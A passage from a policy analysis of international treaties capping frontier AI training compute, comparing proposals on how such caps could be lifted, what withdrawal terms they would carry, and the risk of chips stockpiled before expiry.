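| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Exit after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
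| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades seem too high. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but also says that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused harm, and that an opponent of lifting the limit could stage an incident. A few years without incidents under a cap would be weak evidence that the more capable models built after it was lifted would be safe. A joint project is easy to verify, but if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

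Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy but is the hardest criterion to turn into a rule. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the limit. Governments might reject the estimate because they worry more about unemployment or are less cautious than the council. More technical tests could require a mathematical proof that a model meets safety requirements, or a complete account of the concepts behind its outputs. Researchers can't yet produce either for frontier models.

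A test of resistance to misuse is more practical, but it can be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have lifted its limit too soon.

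Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties failed to agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the ozone negotiations, where governments agreed to do research first and set limits later, but reverses the order because AI develops so fast.

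Scher and colleagues propose an open-ended halt instead. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Possible conditions for ending the halt include a safety research field with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft treaty contains none of these conditions, so its council would decide when to end the halt.

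### Who decides that AI is safe

Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. The Scher draft instead favours a government that wants to keep the halt, because either the United States or China could veto any loosening and prolong the halt after everyone else thought AI was safe. The other government could then accept the longer halt or withdraw.

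The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members had to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not simply let it lapse, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could avoid a lapse in a similar way, by keeping the old cap in force until a majority agreed on a new one, although the United States and China would probably insist on a veto over any increase.

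Under any voting rule, the parties would have to decide whether to raise the cap with incomplete evidence about safety. Researchers can test their safety methods only on models the cap allows, and a method that works on those may fail on a more capable one. Raising the cap in steps would help. If it rose tenfold a year, it would take three years to go from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and inspectors could examine the new models before each increase. They could still be wrong about the next step, so the treaty would need a quick way to lower the cap again.

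### Chips that pile up before expiry

Finke warns that if a limit has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse could spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. They would have a lawful reason to keep buying chips, because customers would still want to use existing models.

Suppose the total capacity of those chips doubled every year for five years. Companies could then do 32 times as much computing in a month as when the limit began. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years. Together, these gains could make the first month-long training run after expiry equivalent to using almost 7,800 times the computing available in a month when the limit began. Without a limit, developers might reach the same point gradually and notice problems in smaller models along the way, so a sudden expiry could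 be more dangerous than steady progress.

The Scher draft reduces this risk by restricting research, but it requires only monitoring of new chips and does not cap their number. An open-ended halt could leave behind an even larger stock of chips. For either plan to end safely, the parties would have to limit the growth of computing capacity or raise the training cap slowly enough that no single run could use most of the stock.

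### Four months' notice

Finke would let a member leave after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outsider that had been far behind obtains enough chips to reach the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take twelve. A member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to train when the outsider was ready. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined.

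The calculation assumes that the member notices at once. If intelligence agencies took two months to identify the site, the outsider could start two months earlier. It also assumes a cap so high that only a large new data centre could reach it. An outsider might already have enough chips to exceed the much lower cap in the Scher draft.

A four-month notice period is shorter than most in the sample that Koremenos and Nau studied, even though members would clearly be tempted to break an AI treaty. A member that wanted to race could give notice, prepare its data and code, and begin training on the day its withdrawal took effect. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP about five months after notifying its rivals.

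Such a state would still have to admit inspectors and obey the cap until the last day, and its rivals would at least have a warning. But they could use the warning only if they had kept their own data centres and research teams ready. A short notice period would encourage every member to do so, which would make it easier for any of them to break out. In practice the treaty would do little more than Daley's plan for advance notice of large training runs.

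Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. They admit that they found no earlier treaty with a withdrawal clause that goes so far. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would hardly surrender its AI industry to leave a treaty it no longer trusted. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These devices could restrain even a great power, but each government would fear that its rival might use them in an unrelated crisis.

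No single notice period for withdrawal can both let members respond quickly to a buildup outside the treaty and restrain a member that wants to leave. In 1936, after Japan left the naval talks, the United States, Britain and France dealt with the first problem separately by signing a treaty that let them exceed its limits if a non-member did. When Japan refused to say what it was building in 1938, they raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons without any of them having to withdraw. An AI treaty could similarly let its members raise the cap together if an outsider came close to it, and require at least a year's notice from a member that wanted to leave for any other reason. The members would still have to agree on what the outsider had built, and a government eager to resume training would have good reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.
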